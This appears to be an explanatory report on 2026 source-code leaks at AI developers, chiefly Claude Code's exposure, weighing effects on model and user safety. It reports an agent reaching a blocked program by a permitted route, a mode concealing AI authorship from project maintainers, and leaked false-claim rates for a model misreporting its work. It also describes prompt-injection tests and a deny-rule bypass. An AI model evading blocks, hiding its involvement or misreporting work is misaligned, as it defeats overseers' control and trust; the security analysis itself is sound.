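# Source-code leaks at AI developers and whether they affect model safety

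## What can leak from an AI developer, and what "model safety" means

In a source-code leak, a company loses control of code it meant to keep private. AI developers had several such leaks in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of its coding tool Claude Code in March. A criminal group offered internal code from the French developer Mistral for sale in May, and outside security researchers reached OpenAI's main code repository in July. No public evidence shows that any of these incidents released the weights of a frontier model, which are the numbers that make up one of the most capable models of its time.

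The Claude Code case shows why a leak's effect on safety is hard to summarize. About 500,000 lines of Anthropic's code leaked onto the internet, but Claude's weights did not (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The leak did not change the model or how it behaved. Yet Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, warned in the same article that details in the code could inform attempts to work around Claude's safeguards. Both statements can be true because the code and the model are separate, and because people use "safety" to mean at least four different concerns.

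### What each asset lets its holder do

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers needed to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explained why a thief would want them first. Producing weights takes computing power, data and good methods, and training GPT-4 alone reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million. Using finished weights takes only enough computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring, but altering the stolen copy would not change the model that the developer's customers use.

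Product code is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. For agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, engineers also call it the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source of eleven coding harnesses and finds the same parts in nearly all of them: a loop that alternates between the model and its tools, a connection to the model, the tools, memory, permission checks, coordination of several agents, and ways for users to add features. Someone with the product code can study these parts, copy the design, look for bugs and change their own copy, but the code cannot answer questions without a model. A harness can also be very small. The core of Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness, is roughly 100 lines, and its developers report test results in the same range as those of systems a thousand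 times larger. The figures are self-reported and come from different models, so they support only a loose comparison.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer's software sends to the model before the user's text. It is stored in the product code or on the developer's servers. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, the system prompt in that product is sent with every request and covers tool use, safe behaviour and the format of answers. Someone who reads a system prompt can search it for gaps or reuse it with another model, but it gives them no control over the model that other people use.

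Research code is the software a developer uses to train, test and serve its models. Its main value to an outsider is its algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods that make training or running a model cheaper or better. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these methods also exist in documents, messages and employees' heads, so a developer cannot lock them on one server as it can with weights. Someone who has the research code can try to reproduce the methods, but still needs data and a great deal of hardware to train a model, because the methods do not contain the weights. Stolen weights, however, can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

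Training data is the text and other material from which a model learns. RAND considered it less exclusive than the other assets, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Someone who obtained it could use it to train a model if they had the hardware and methods, and might find private or licensed material in it. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) listed training datasets, models and algorithmic secrets among the things that intruders and disloyal insiders might take. She treated distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities, as a separate route. It requires only ordinary access to the other model, not a leak.

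Credentials are keys, tokens and certificates that let their holder use, read or change a system. They contain no knowledge about AI, and their value depends on what they give access to. A credential that only allows reading threatens confidentiality (whether outsiders can read something), while one that allows writing threatens integrity (whether outsiders can change something). The researchers who reached OpenAI's repository used employees' sign-in tokens, which let them read files and submit a proposed change to one document, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried. The proposal did not go through, and OpenAI revoked the tokens. This remedy works only for credentials, because a company cannot revoke a file that strangers have already downloaded.

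### How large the files are

The assets also differ enormously in size. The file that exposed Claude Code was a source map, a debugging file that links a compressed program back to the readable code its engineers wrote. It measured 59.8 MB, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). The group that took Mistral's code advertised about 5 GB in some 450 repositories, a figure that TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* took from the sellers. For a model, assume a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and one byte of storage for each:

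- 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 1 TB
- 1 TB ÷ 59.8 MB ≈ 16,700
- 1 TB ÷ 5 GB = 200
- 5 GB ÷ 59.8 MB ≈ 84

At 100 megabits per second, the source map takes about five seconds to copy, the repositories about seven minutes, and the model about 22 hours.

The trillion is a round number for illustration. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the result, and the compressed four-bit formats that some operators use would roughly halve it. The order of magnitude fits the little information that is public. In 2023 VentureBeat described Claude's weights as a terabyte-sized file, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, told the outlet that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect it.

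RAND concluded that the large size of weights makes it easier for a developer to notice or block their copying. A packaging slip like the one that exposed the source map could hardly release a terabyte unnoticed. But an algorithmic secret worth years of work may fit into a short conversation, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged such secrets harder to protect than weights.

### One request through a coding agent

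The division between product code and model is easiest to see by following one request. Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, an example that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also uses.

The product code runs on the programmer's computer. It combines the request with the system prompt, the earlier conversation, any project instructions and a description of the available tools, then sends all of this text over an encrypted connection to a server that hosts the model. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude may run on Anthropic's own service or on a cloud platform from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

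The server uses the model's weights to turn this text into a reply. For a task like this one, the reply is usually a tool call, a structured request to use a tool, here to run the test suite. The developer can also place filters on the server, such as checks on incoming text and answers, and monitoring that leads to account bans. Anthropic's glossary describes one such filter, a server-side probe that scans tool results for suspicious content when Claude Code runs in its "auto" mode.

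The server then sends the tool call back to the programmer's computer. A model can only produce output, so the product code has to run the command. It first checks the command against the user's permission rules, starting with rules that forbid an action, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it. Depending on the settings, it may also run the command in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network. The product code then adds the test results to the conversation and sends everything to the server again. This cycle repeats, often dozens of times, until the model returns a final answer.

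Someone who obtains the complete product code can change anything that runs on their own computer, such as by deleting the permission checks, replacing the system prompt or adding tools. Ordinary customers can already do much of this, since Claude Code has a command-line option that replaces the system prompt and a permission mode named "bypassPermissions". A modified copy still can't compute Claude's replies without the weights, so it has to send its text to a server that holds them, under an account that the operator accepts, and any filters on that server still apply.

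Her other choice is to connect the code to a different model. Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined work with models from many providers. Others need some engineering first. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which compares five published harnesses, found that Google's Gemini CLI connects directly to Google's own model service and has no layer for alternatives. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) tried both arrangements in a business setting. The programmers used Claude Code with Anthropic's hosted models in one period, and in the other they used Opencode, an open-source harness, with a version of GLM on four Nvidia B200 chips of their own. GLM is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights on purpose. In the second arrangement, no requests reach Anthropic, so its filters don't apply and safety depends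 on GLM and the people who operate it. This arrangement didn't require a leak, because both the harness and the model were free to download.

### Four meanings of safety

In the narrowest sense, a model's safety concerns what it is disposed to do, such as whether it deceives its user or takes destructive steps that nobody requested. These dispositions come from the weights and the text the model receives, so the same weights can act differently under a different system prompt or with different tools. In a submission to the US government, the code-hosting company GitHub (2024) argued that regulators should assess whole systems because a model alone does not determine what a system does. A stranger with altered product code may therefore see Claude behave differently in her own sessions, but Claude stays the same for everyone else.

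People also call a model safe when its safeguards stop harmful use. Some safeguards are trained into the model, above all its refusals of dangerous requests. Others, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, operate around it. A leak can weaken this kind of safety if it reveals how a check works and where it fails. That was Paz's worry about Claude Code. InfoQ (2026) reported that other observers thought the damage was smaller than the headlines suggested, because every customer's installed program already contained the prompts in readable form and the code in minified form, with its original names and comments removed. InfoQ itself still considered the readable version of the code a qualitatively different level of exposure.

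This dispute is about marginal risk, the risk that a leak or release adds to what people could already do. GitHub used the idea to defend open-weight models, arguing that the evidence available in 2024 did not justify government restrictions. It granted that such models add some risk from malicious users, who can run them without filters or monitoring. GitHub has an interest in the outcome because it hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, but marginal risk is a neutral test that applies equally well to stolen code.

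A third concern is users' security. A coding agent can run any command that its user could run, so whoever deceives the agent may gain access to the user's files and passwords. VentureBeat argued that the leaked code helps attackers design malicious repositories that trick Claude Code into running commands before the user sees a warning, but it cited no such attack. A successful attack would compromise a programmer's computer, and the cause might be an ordinary software bug rather than any bad disposition in the model.

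In its widest sense, model safety covers the whole field. If a leak helps more organisations build strong models sooner, the risk from AI may rise even though the original model and its safeguards are unchanged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that stolen methods could save a rival years of work and, in some cases, lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. It is much less clear how much of any rival's progress comes from theft. Toner cautioned senators against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, since Chinese researchers also innovate. Not everyone accepts that wider access is harmful. A policy brief by Stanford and Princeton scholars, which VentureBeat quoted in 2023, credited open models with increasing competition and transparency.

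### Five questions to put to a leak

How the material got out affects the answers. In an exposure, the developer accidentally puts the material where outsiders can read it, as Anthropic did, and the readers gain no access to the company's systems. A theft is deliberate, and a thief who could copy files may also have changed some. The OpenAI case fits neither category neatly, because the researchers broke in on purpose but stopped when they saw that they could reach sensitive data, and reported what they had found. Deliberate publication is not a leak, and a company that publishes by choice can remove keys and private comments first. OpenAI and Mistral develop their coding harnesses in the open, as Google did with Gemini CLI before it announced a closed successor.

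Five questions separate the leaks that matter for safety from those that mostly embarrass the developer:

1. What exactly got out?
2. Can the holder run the model?
3. Can the holder strip its safeguards?
4. Can the holder change what other people run?
5. Does the material speed up other developers?

The table gives the usual answers for each asset on its own.

| Asset | Run the model? | Strip its safeguards? | Change what others run? | Speed up other developers? |
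|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product code | No; it needs an account with the developer or another model | Only the checks in the holder's own copy | No | Somewhat, in building agents |
| System prompt | No | No, though it may help in finding gaps | No | Slightly |
| Research code and algorithmic secrets | No | No, though they may show how filters work | No | Yes, given hardware and data |
| Training data | No | No | No | Yes, given hardware and methods |
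| Credentials | Sometimes, on the developer's servers, until it revokes them | Only if they open the systems that run the safeguards | Yes, if they allow changes | Only through what they open |
| Weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | No | Yes |

Real incidents often span several rows. Product code may contain a forgotten key, which is why Anthropic stated in March that its leak had involved no credentials. The attackers at Mistral copied repositories and, the company told reporters, also briefly contaminated some of its SDK packages, the software components that customers install to connect their own programs to Mistral's models. Unlike the copied repositories, the contaminated packages could alter things on a customer's computer.

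## The exposure of Claude Code's source in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has accidentally published the source code of Claude Code at least twice, both times by shipping a debugging file with the program. The first exposure came in February 2025, with an early version of the tool. According to Nolan, outsiders could see how the program worked and how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic later withdrew the software and took the public code down. By then the code had spread. According to *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map*, a post on the developer blog CodePawl, Anthropic also purged the package from the download cache, but someone recovered the code from a text editor's undo history.

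GitHub publishes the copyright complaints it receives, including two from Anthropic dated 10 March 2025. In one, Anthropic (2025) named a repository that held the code, along with fewer than 200 of its forks (linked copies made by other users). GitHub disabled 438 repositories, because it disables a whole network of forks when the network has more than 100 members and the complainant alleges that all or most of them infringe as much as the original. Anthropic had made that allegation after reviewing a sample.

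In the other complaint, Anthropic (2025) objected to OpenAGI, a coding assistant that a developer built from the extracted code after deleting the login step. OpenAGI's users still had to supply a key for Anthropic's service. GitHub processed the complaint against 15 repositories.

Accounts differ on whether the 2026 leak was the second or the third. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* counted two leaks, and CodePawl counted at least three. They may have counted 2025 differently, since a company blog, Noqta (2026), named two early versions, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, that included source maps.

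### Version 2.1.88

On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of its Mythos model in a public data store. On 31 March, the company released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The package included its source map.

Before release, a build tool merges a program's files, deletes the engineers' comments and shortens the names, so that a function called "checkPermission" might become "a". An error report then points to a meaningless position in a huge block of text. A source map links each position to the original file, line and name. It can also include the complete original text, in which case anyone with the map can read the program much as the engineers wrote it.

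Readers could get the code from the leaked map in two ways. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026) reported that the map file itself contained the complete text. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* described a link in the file to a ZIP archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, which anyone could download. Both gave access to about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. The leak occurred because Bun, the software that Anthropic uses to build and run Claude Code, produces source maps unless an engineer turns them off. One line in a configuration file would have kept the map out of the package.

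Chaofan Shou found the exposed source code within hours. According to VentureBeat (2026), he was an intern at Solayer Labs and posted a download link on X at 4:23 am Eastern time. One post with such a link passed 21 million views, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blunder exposes 2,000 lines of Claude Code's internal source code*. Other users copied the files to GitHub, where some repositories gained more than 84,000 stars (similar to bookmarks) and 82,000 forks (copies), according to the security company Zscaler (2026).

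Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day, calling it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on X that releases involved several manual steps and the team had done one of them incorrectly. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* collects posts in which he blamed the process rather than any individual. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes further posts in which he wrote that no one had been fired and that the remedy was more automation, with Claude checking the results.

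Roy Paz of LayerX, whom Nolan consulted, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, because a release process that relies on a person remembering a step offers little protection when that person forgets.

### Taking the copies down

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 from npm and sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing copies. GitHub applied the same rule as in 2025 and disabled more than 8,100 repositories, about 18 times as many as the year before.

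Some of these repositories had nothing to do with the leak. Anthropic also keeps a public Claude Code repository, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that developers who had forked it received takedown notices too. One fork contained only skills, examples and documentation. Cherny wrote that targeting these forks was unintentional, and his colleague Thariq Shihipar called it "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, relaying PCMag, reported that Anthropic then reduced its request to one repository and the 96 forks listed in its notice. The 8,100 figure therefore overstates how much leaked code GitHub removed. In early April, Zscaler still described the code as available in hundreds of public repositories, more than the 97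 covered by the reduced request.

Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, used an AI tool to rebuild Claude Code's core in Python within hours and published the result as "claw-code". Root.cz's *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků* reported that work on a Rust version had also begun and that the project collected 50,000 stars in two hours. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas in it, so a takedown notice does not cover a genuine reimplementation. It is unsettled whether claw-code qualifies as one, and Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* placed it in a legal grey area. The project stayed online. PiunikaWeb also counted OpenCode among the rewrites, but that must be a mistake, because Anthropic had sent OpenCode's developers legal threats ten days before the leak.

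The takedowns only partly worked. PiunikaWeb found direct copies harder to locate afterward, which matters if the aim is to keep casual users away. But takedowns don't remove private copies or erase what competitors have learned about the design. Anthropic's remaining option is to change the program so that the leaked version goes out of date. The developer alex000kim (2026), who read the source on the morning of the leak, thought this would work for the code but not for the company's plans, which rivals had now seen.

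### What readers found

Most published accounts of the exposed code come from people who read half a million lines in a day or two, and some details are unreliable. InfoQ reported that one component, the query engine, had about 46,000 lines. CodePawl's list has "46K" next to the file of that name, apparently as its size, so InfoQ may have mistaken bytes for lines. Findings that several readers describe in the same way are more trustworthy.

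The exposed code most relevant to safety decides whether the agent may run a command, and both attackers and customers can read it. InfoQ reported roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission check. Shell commands, which let an agent delete files or start programs, get the most scrutiny. alex000kim counted 23 numbered checks on them, and VentureBeat put the validation code at more than 2,500 lines. The checks block 18 built-in commands of one shell, look for invisible characters that could disguise a command, and guard against a bypass that came up in a review through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security bugs.

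The system prompts showed that Anthropic shapes much of the agent's behavior through written instructions. When Claude Code splits a job among several agents, it coordinates them through a prompt that instructs the lead agent, "Do not rubber-stamp weak work". Other instructions tell the model to treat its saved notes as hints and check them against the actual files. VentureBeat also mentioned an "assertiveness counterweight", meant to stop the model from rewriting code too aggressively.

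Two features were meant to hinder distillation. When the first is on, the program has Anthropic's server add descriptions of fake tools to the prompt, so that anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model also collects false data. The second replaces the model's text between tool calls with a summary, which keeps the full reasoning out of a recording. alex000kim found that the second applied only to Anthropic's own staff, and judged that a determined copier could get around both after about an hour with the source. He considered legal action the real protection. He also described a check that lets the server confirm that a request comes from the official program, and connected it to Anthropic's dispute with OpenCode, whose users had accessed Claude at subscription prices. The check protects revenue more than it prevents harm, but it also helps Anthropic control who uses its model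 and how.

"Undercover mode" raised a question of honesty. When Anthropic's employees use Claude Code to contribute to public software projects, the mode instructs the model not to mention internal codenames, Slack channels or the name Claude Code. Trend Micro described the purpose as protecting internal information. InfoQ and alex000kim pointed out that the instructions also conceal that an AI took part, so the people who maintain a project may review a change without knowing how its author produced it. Protecting internal information is ordinary confidentiality, but concealing the AI's involvement withholds a fact that outsiders might want. Employees can force the mode on but not off. The customer version omits it, so outsiders could hardly have learned of it without the original source.

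Claude Code also searches users' messages for swear words and phrases such as "this sucks". Rahat Chowdhury, a developer quoted by Futurism, found that a match doesn't change the program's behaviour but sends a record marked as negative to Anthropic's analytics. Cherny confirmed that the company uses these records as one sign of whether people are having a good experience, and plots the results on a dashboard. This is a matter of privacy and disclosure, with no evident effect on what the model can or will do.

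Zscaler counted 44 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. More than 20 of them controlled features that Anthropic had not shipped, including a virtual pet. Of the unreleased features, KAIROS has the clearest bearing on safety. It would let Claude Code run permanently in the background, act on things it notices and reorganise its memory while the user is idle. alex000kim found scheduled tasks and subscriptions to GitHub events, but couldn't tell how close the feature was to release. Because an absent user can't answer permission requests, such a mode would depend more on the automatic checks.

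The code also contained figures on a model codenamed Capybara. VentureBeat reported that internal comments listed a false-claims rate of 29 to 30 percent for its eighth version, up from 16.7 percent for the fourth. The increase matters for safety because a coding agent that misreports its work is harder to supervise. But VentureBeat did not explain what counted as a false claim or how Anthropic had tested for it, so the figures can't be compared with published error rates.

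It is also unclear which model the figures describe. VentureBeat and InfoQ identified Capybara as a variant of Claude 4.6. Nolan identified it as Mythos, a tier above Opus, based on Anthropic's own draft announcement, which is better evidence. If she is right, the figures describe development versions of a model that Anthropic had not yet released, not the Claude models that customers were using in March.

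The false-claims figures were in comments, which build tools delete, so they were probably new to everyone outside Anthropic. Undercover mode was probably new as well, but the prompts and much of the program's logic were not.

### Malware under the leak's name

The best-documented harm came from criminals who used the leak to spread malware. A GitHub user called idbzoomh posted a repository offering what looked like a working copy of the leaked program, with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. The download instead installed Vidar, which steals passwords, session tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source code leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reported that the repository appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code" before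 it was removed.

Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) dates the upload of the first malicious file to the afternoon of 31 March, Pacific time, roughly half a day after Shou's post. By 7 April users had downloaded the latest version 533 times. Trend Micro could not retrieve the counts for earlier versions, and a download does not prove an infection, so the number of victims is unknown. The company scanned for repositories from the week after the leak, found 104 with related keywords, and confirmed that two were malicious.

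These criminals had been running the same scheme since February under the names of more than 25 other products, including GitHub Copilot and a fake Bloomberg terminal. Trend Micro noted that they needed the publicity, not the source code. The leak probably brought them some victims they would otherwise have missed, but they could continue the campaign under another popular name. PiunikaWeb also reported suspicious npm packages aimed at developers trying to compile the leaked files. This tactic depended more directly on the code being available.

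Another attack on the same day had a separate cause. Someone had published malicious versions of axios, a software library that Claude Code uses. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC on 31 March may have received a program that gives attackers remote control of the computer. That window closed about five hours before Shou's post. InfoQ and VentureBeat both treated the attack as unrelated to the leak.

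The OECD's incident monitor classified the leak as an AI incident because it violated intellectual property rights. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026), whose explanation is AI-generated, described no physical harm or harm to health.

### What did not get out

According to Zscaler, the leak did not include Claude's weights, user data or "safety pipelines". Zscaler does not define that last term, but it presumably refers to safeguards outside the program that customers run. The assurance that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials comes mainly from Anthropic. Outsiders could check part of it, because thousands of people searched the files and a working key would have been an obvious thing to look for. Zscaler lists sign-in procedures and permission logic among the exposed material, but no keys.

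## Whether published product code makes a model or its users less safe

The exposure of Claude Code left Claude itself unchanged, so any argument that it reduced safety has to go through the software around the model and the people who run it. That argument has three premises:

1. The code shows how the agent's permission checks and filters work.
2. Attackers find flaws faster when they can read the code.
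3. Flaws in an agent that can open files and run commands harm the people who use it.

If all three are true, publishing the code makes users less safe until the developer fixes the flaws. This doesn't mean the model is less safe, because a flaw in a permission check affects what happens after Claude proposes a command, not which commands Claude tends to propose.

### What the code tells an attacker

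The first premise holds for the checks that run on a user's own computer. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*, compared the exposed files to an operational blueprint. She thought they gave real insight into how the tool enforces permissions and resists abuse, but were "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation". Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* lists some of what the files contain: forbidden commands and patterns, a classifier that judges actions in automatic mode, and a rule that stops the agent after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

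The premise is weaker for filters on Anthropic's servers, because the package did not contain them. Every customer already had the program in compressed form, so the leak mainly added readable names and the engineers' comments. Comments can help someone looking for flaws, because engineers use them to record their assumptions.

### Flaws found before the leak and after it

Researchers found serious flaws in Claude Code well before March 2026. Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point reported three to Anthropic between July and October 2025. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) made them public on 25 February, about five weeks before the exposure. All three involved settings files included in a software project. If a programmer opened a stranger's project in Claude Code, it could run the stranger's commands without properly asking for consent, or send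 the programmer's Anthropic key to the stranger's server.

Two of the three flaws are listed in the public CVE register, as CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives them severity scores of 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10. Anthropic fixed all three flaws, each within 19 to 61 days.

Donenfeld and Vanunu describe reading the public documentation, trying settings and watching the traffic their own copy of the program sent. The earlier leak of February 2025 can hardly explain their success, since the first flaw was in a feature Anthropic had only recently released. Keeping the source private did not stop competent outsiders from finding ways to run commands on users' machines.

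The exposed source led to further discoveries, the best documented of which is in Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*. Claude Code lets users set "deny" rules that forbid particular commands, but Adversa AI found that it stopped applying these rules to commands with too many parts and asked the user for permission instead. Anthropic's engineers had set the limit because checking very long commands froze the program, and they reasoned in a code comment that legitimate commands are never that long. They hadn't allowed for a malicious project that leads the model to write such a long command.

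There is strong evidence that the leak led to this discovery. Adversa AI cites the file, the lines, the comment and an internal ticket number. It also found a second version of the check in the same code, which handled long commands correctly but was not switched on in the builds customers received. Someone watching the program from outside could have discovered the faulty limit, but not the unused fix. By 4 April, four days after the leak, a new release seemed to have fixed the problem.

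In Adversa AI's own test, Claude Code displayed a message that the command had too many parts to check and asked whether to proceed. A person at the keyboard could have refused, so Adversa AI's description of the rules as "silently bypassed" is too strong. The risk is greater when nobody is watching. IT Brief New Zealand, which also credits the discovery to the leaked source, pointed out that many companies run coding agents with automatic approval.

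Phoenix Security began searching for flaws on the evening of the leak. It used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, to list more than 100 possible flaws, narrowed them to eight, and confirmed three that could let an attacker run commands. It reported the first to Anthropic less than thirteen hours after Chaofan Shou posted the download link. The company writes in *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* that the leak "led us to the discovery". It sells security tools and gains from the publicity, but the timing supports its account.

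Anthropic and Phoenix Security disagree about how serious the three flaws are. Anthropic replied that one was by design and resembled a feature of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. It closed the report on another as merely informative, because an attacker would already need control over settings on the victim's machine. Phoenix Security answered that such settings often arrive in ordinary project files, which outsiders can propose changes to, and that Git's version of the feature has led to seven registered flaws since 2020.

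The official records do not resolve this dispute. NVD's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, names the company VulnCheck as its source, not Anthropic. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) rates the worst of the three reported vulnerabilities at 9.3 (critical). That score is based on the disputed assumption that an attacker can influence the relevant settings.

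The second premise is therefore probably true, though nobody can say how much the source sped up the search for flaws. The leak also drew many people to that search, and they might have found some of these flaws just as quickly if they had spent the same week on the compressed program with the same AI tools.

### From a flaw to a harmed user

A coding agent acts with its user's permissions, so the third premise is sound in principle. Check Point added that one stolen key could expose, change or delete files that a whole team shares. But Check Point, Adversa AI and Phoenix Security all used their own tests to demonstrate the flaws they reported. In the cases where attackers harmed users of coding agents on a large scale, they didn't need any private code.

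One such case concerns Agent Skills, folders of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace to steal credentials. Another campaign, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. The installation count overstates the number of victims, but the scale is still far beyond anything traced to the Claude Code leak.

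The attackers exploited features described in the public specification. A skill mixes instructions with data, a single approval gives it lasting authority, and the main marketplaces require no security review. Li and colleagues concluded that the most severe threats come from this design and that small repairs to individual products can't remove them.

Users' own settings also matter a great deal. For *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 23 coding tasks containing misleading material, such as a maintenance note that presents a harmful action as a routine step. They ran six harnesses, all with the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and checked afterward whether the harmful action had taken place. The share of attack checks that succeeded was 29.2 percent when the harness asked for approval and 95.6 percent when it approved everything automatically. A second AI model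 answered the approval requests in place of a human, so the 29.2 percent figure could be quite different for real users. Even so, a programmer who turns off the approval prompts probably takes on more risk than the leak added.

The model can also prevent harm when a permission check fails. During Adversa AI's tests, Claude refused to run some plainly malicious commands, according to SecurityWeek. Those refusals come from training, which the leak did not affect. Adversa AI warned that a better-disguised attack could get past them.

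### Kerckhoffs's principle and the open rivals

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. An owner can change a key in minutes, but a design is hard to replace once people know it. By this standard, the leak of Claude Code's source should not have made it less secure, and a permission rule that fails for anyone who knows its limit was already defective when Anthropic shipped it.

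Adversa AI fairly invokes the principle to criticize Anthropic's engineering. But the principle is a design goal, and publishing a program that falls short of it can still be harmful. A program of half a million lines will fall short somewhere, and for a while after a leak, attackers may know about defects that the developer hasn't yet fixed.

OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI offer a more direct comparison, because people can read the source of both. Zhu and colleagues, whose data run to the end of August 2026, list them among 27 open-source harnesses, alongside 13 closed ones. They use "open-source" loosely, since the 27 include Claude Code, whose source they took from an unofficial copy of the leaked files. The label therefore shows that researchers could obtain the code, not that a licence lets others reuse it.

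The open rivals show that a large developer can offer a coding agent without hiding how its permission checks work. They also reduce what an attacker gains from Anthropic's code. Barbaste and colleagues found that most harnesses have the same main parts, so anyone can study a public one to learn how such agents generally handle commands. But an accidental release isn't necessarily as safe as a planned one, because Anthropic's engineers wrote their comments for one another, whereas OpenAI's engineers write Codex CLI knowing that strangers will read it.

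### Where secrecy still does some work

Kerckhoffs was concerned with ciphers, whose security depends entirely on keeping one small key secret. Some defences in an AI product have no equivalent of a key. For example, Claude Code could insert fake tool descriptions to spoil distillation data, but these decoys stop working on anyone who can recognise them. The leak did destroy something of value, but it mainly reduced Anthropic's lead over competitors and did not make users less secure.

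It is less clear whether publishing detection rules reduces safety. Someone who can read a list of forbidden patterns can avoid them, but attackers can often guess what to avoid without the list. The open harness gptme has a filter that looks for known patterns of malicious instructions in the text its tools return. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, turning this filter on reduced successful attack checks only from 16 to 14 out of 60. The filter had little effect on attacks that resembled ordinary steps in a job, and keeping its patterns secret would not have changed that.

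In another of their tests, Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness, blocked a forbidden program, and the agent then ran the same program by a permitted route. The agent was only trying to finish what it took to be its task, and nobody had studied the harness's source code to set this up.

Secrecy helps most with classifiers, which are models trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Every classifier makes mistakes, and someone with a private copy could spend as long as they liked looking for them. Without a copy, they have to test the live service, where the developer can notice the attempts and close the account. Developers therefore have good reason to keep these filters on a server. A leak of product code does limited damage to a filter kept there, and the developer can retrain it without waiting for customers to update anything.

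### AI tools and the value of hidden code

AI tools could either raise or lower the value of keeping code secret. They help people search source code for flaws, as Phoenix Security did, which makes a leaked file more useful to an attacker. They also help people work out what a program does when they don't have its source, and this makes secrecy less useful.

In its technical account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners at first, Anthropic reported that the model could find unknown flaws in open-source software and could also reverse-engineer closed-source programs. According to Penligent, a security company that relayed Anthropic's account, the model first turns a compiled program back into plausible source code, a task at which Anthropic called it "extremely capable". It then searches for flaws using both the reconstruction and the original program. In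 a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic also said it expected its partners to use the model for "black box testing of binaries", which means testing compiled programs without their source.

Customers receive Claude Code as compressed JavaScript, which is much easier to reverse-engineer than a compiled program. If a model can rebuild source code from a stripped binary, it can presumably make sense of compressed JavaScript too. AI is therefore likely to reduce how much a leak adds to what attackers can already learn about software installed on customers' machines.

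Outsiders have no copy of code that runs only on a company's own servers, so a leak gives them something they could not otherwise get, and AI lets them search it faster. Secrecy may well become more valuable for this kind of code.

It is less certain how much today's models have shifted the balance. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call Mythos Preview a step-change over earlier models in turning flaws into working attacks. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the model's reputation. flyingpenguin (2026), a critic of the company, objected in June that Anthropic had shown only 75 fixes for 23,019 reported vulnerabilities. The critic also said that independent teams had reproduced the findings Anthropic showcased, using cheaper and open-weight models.

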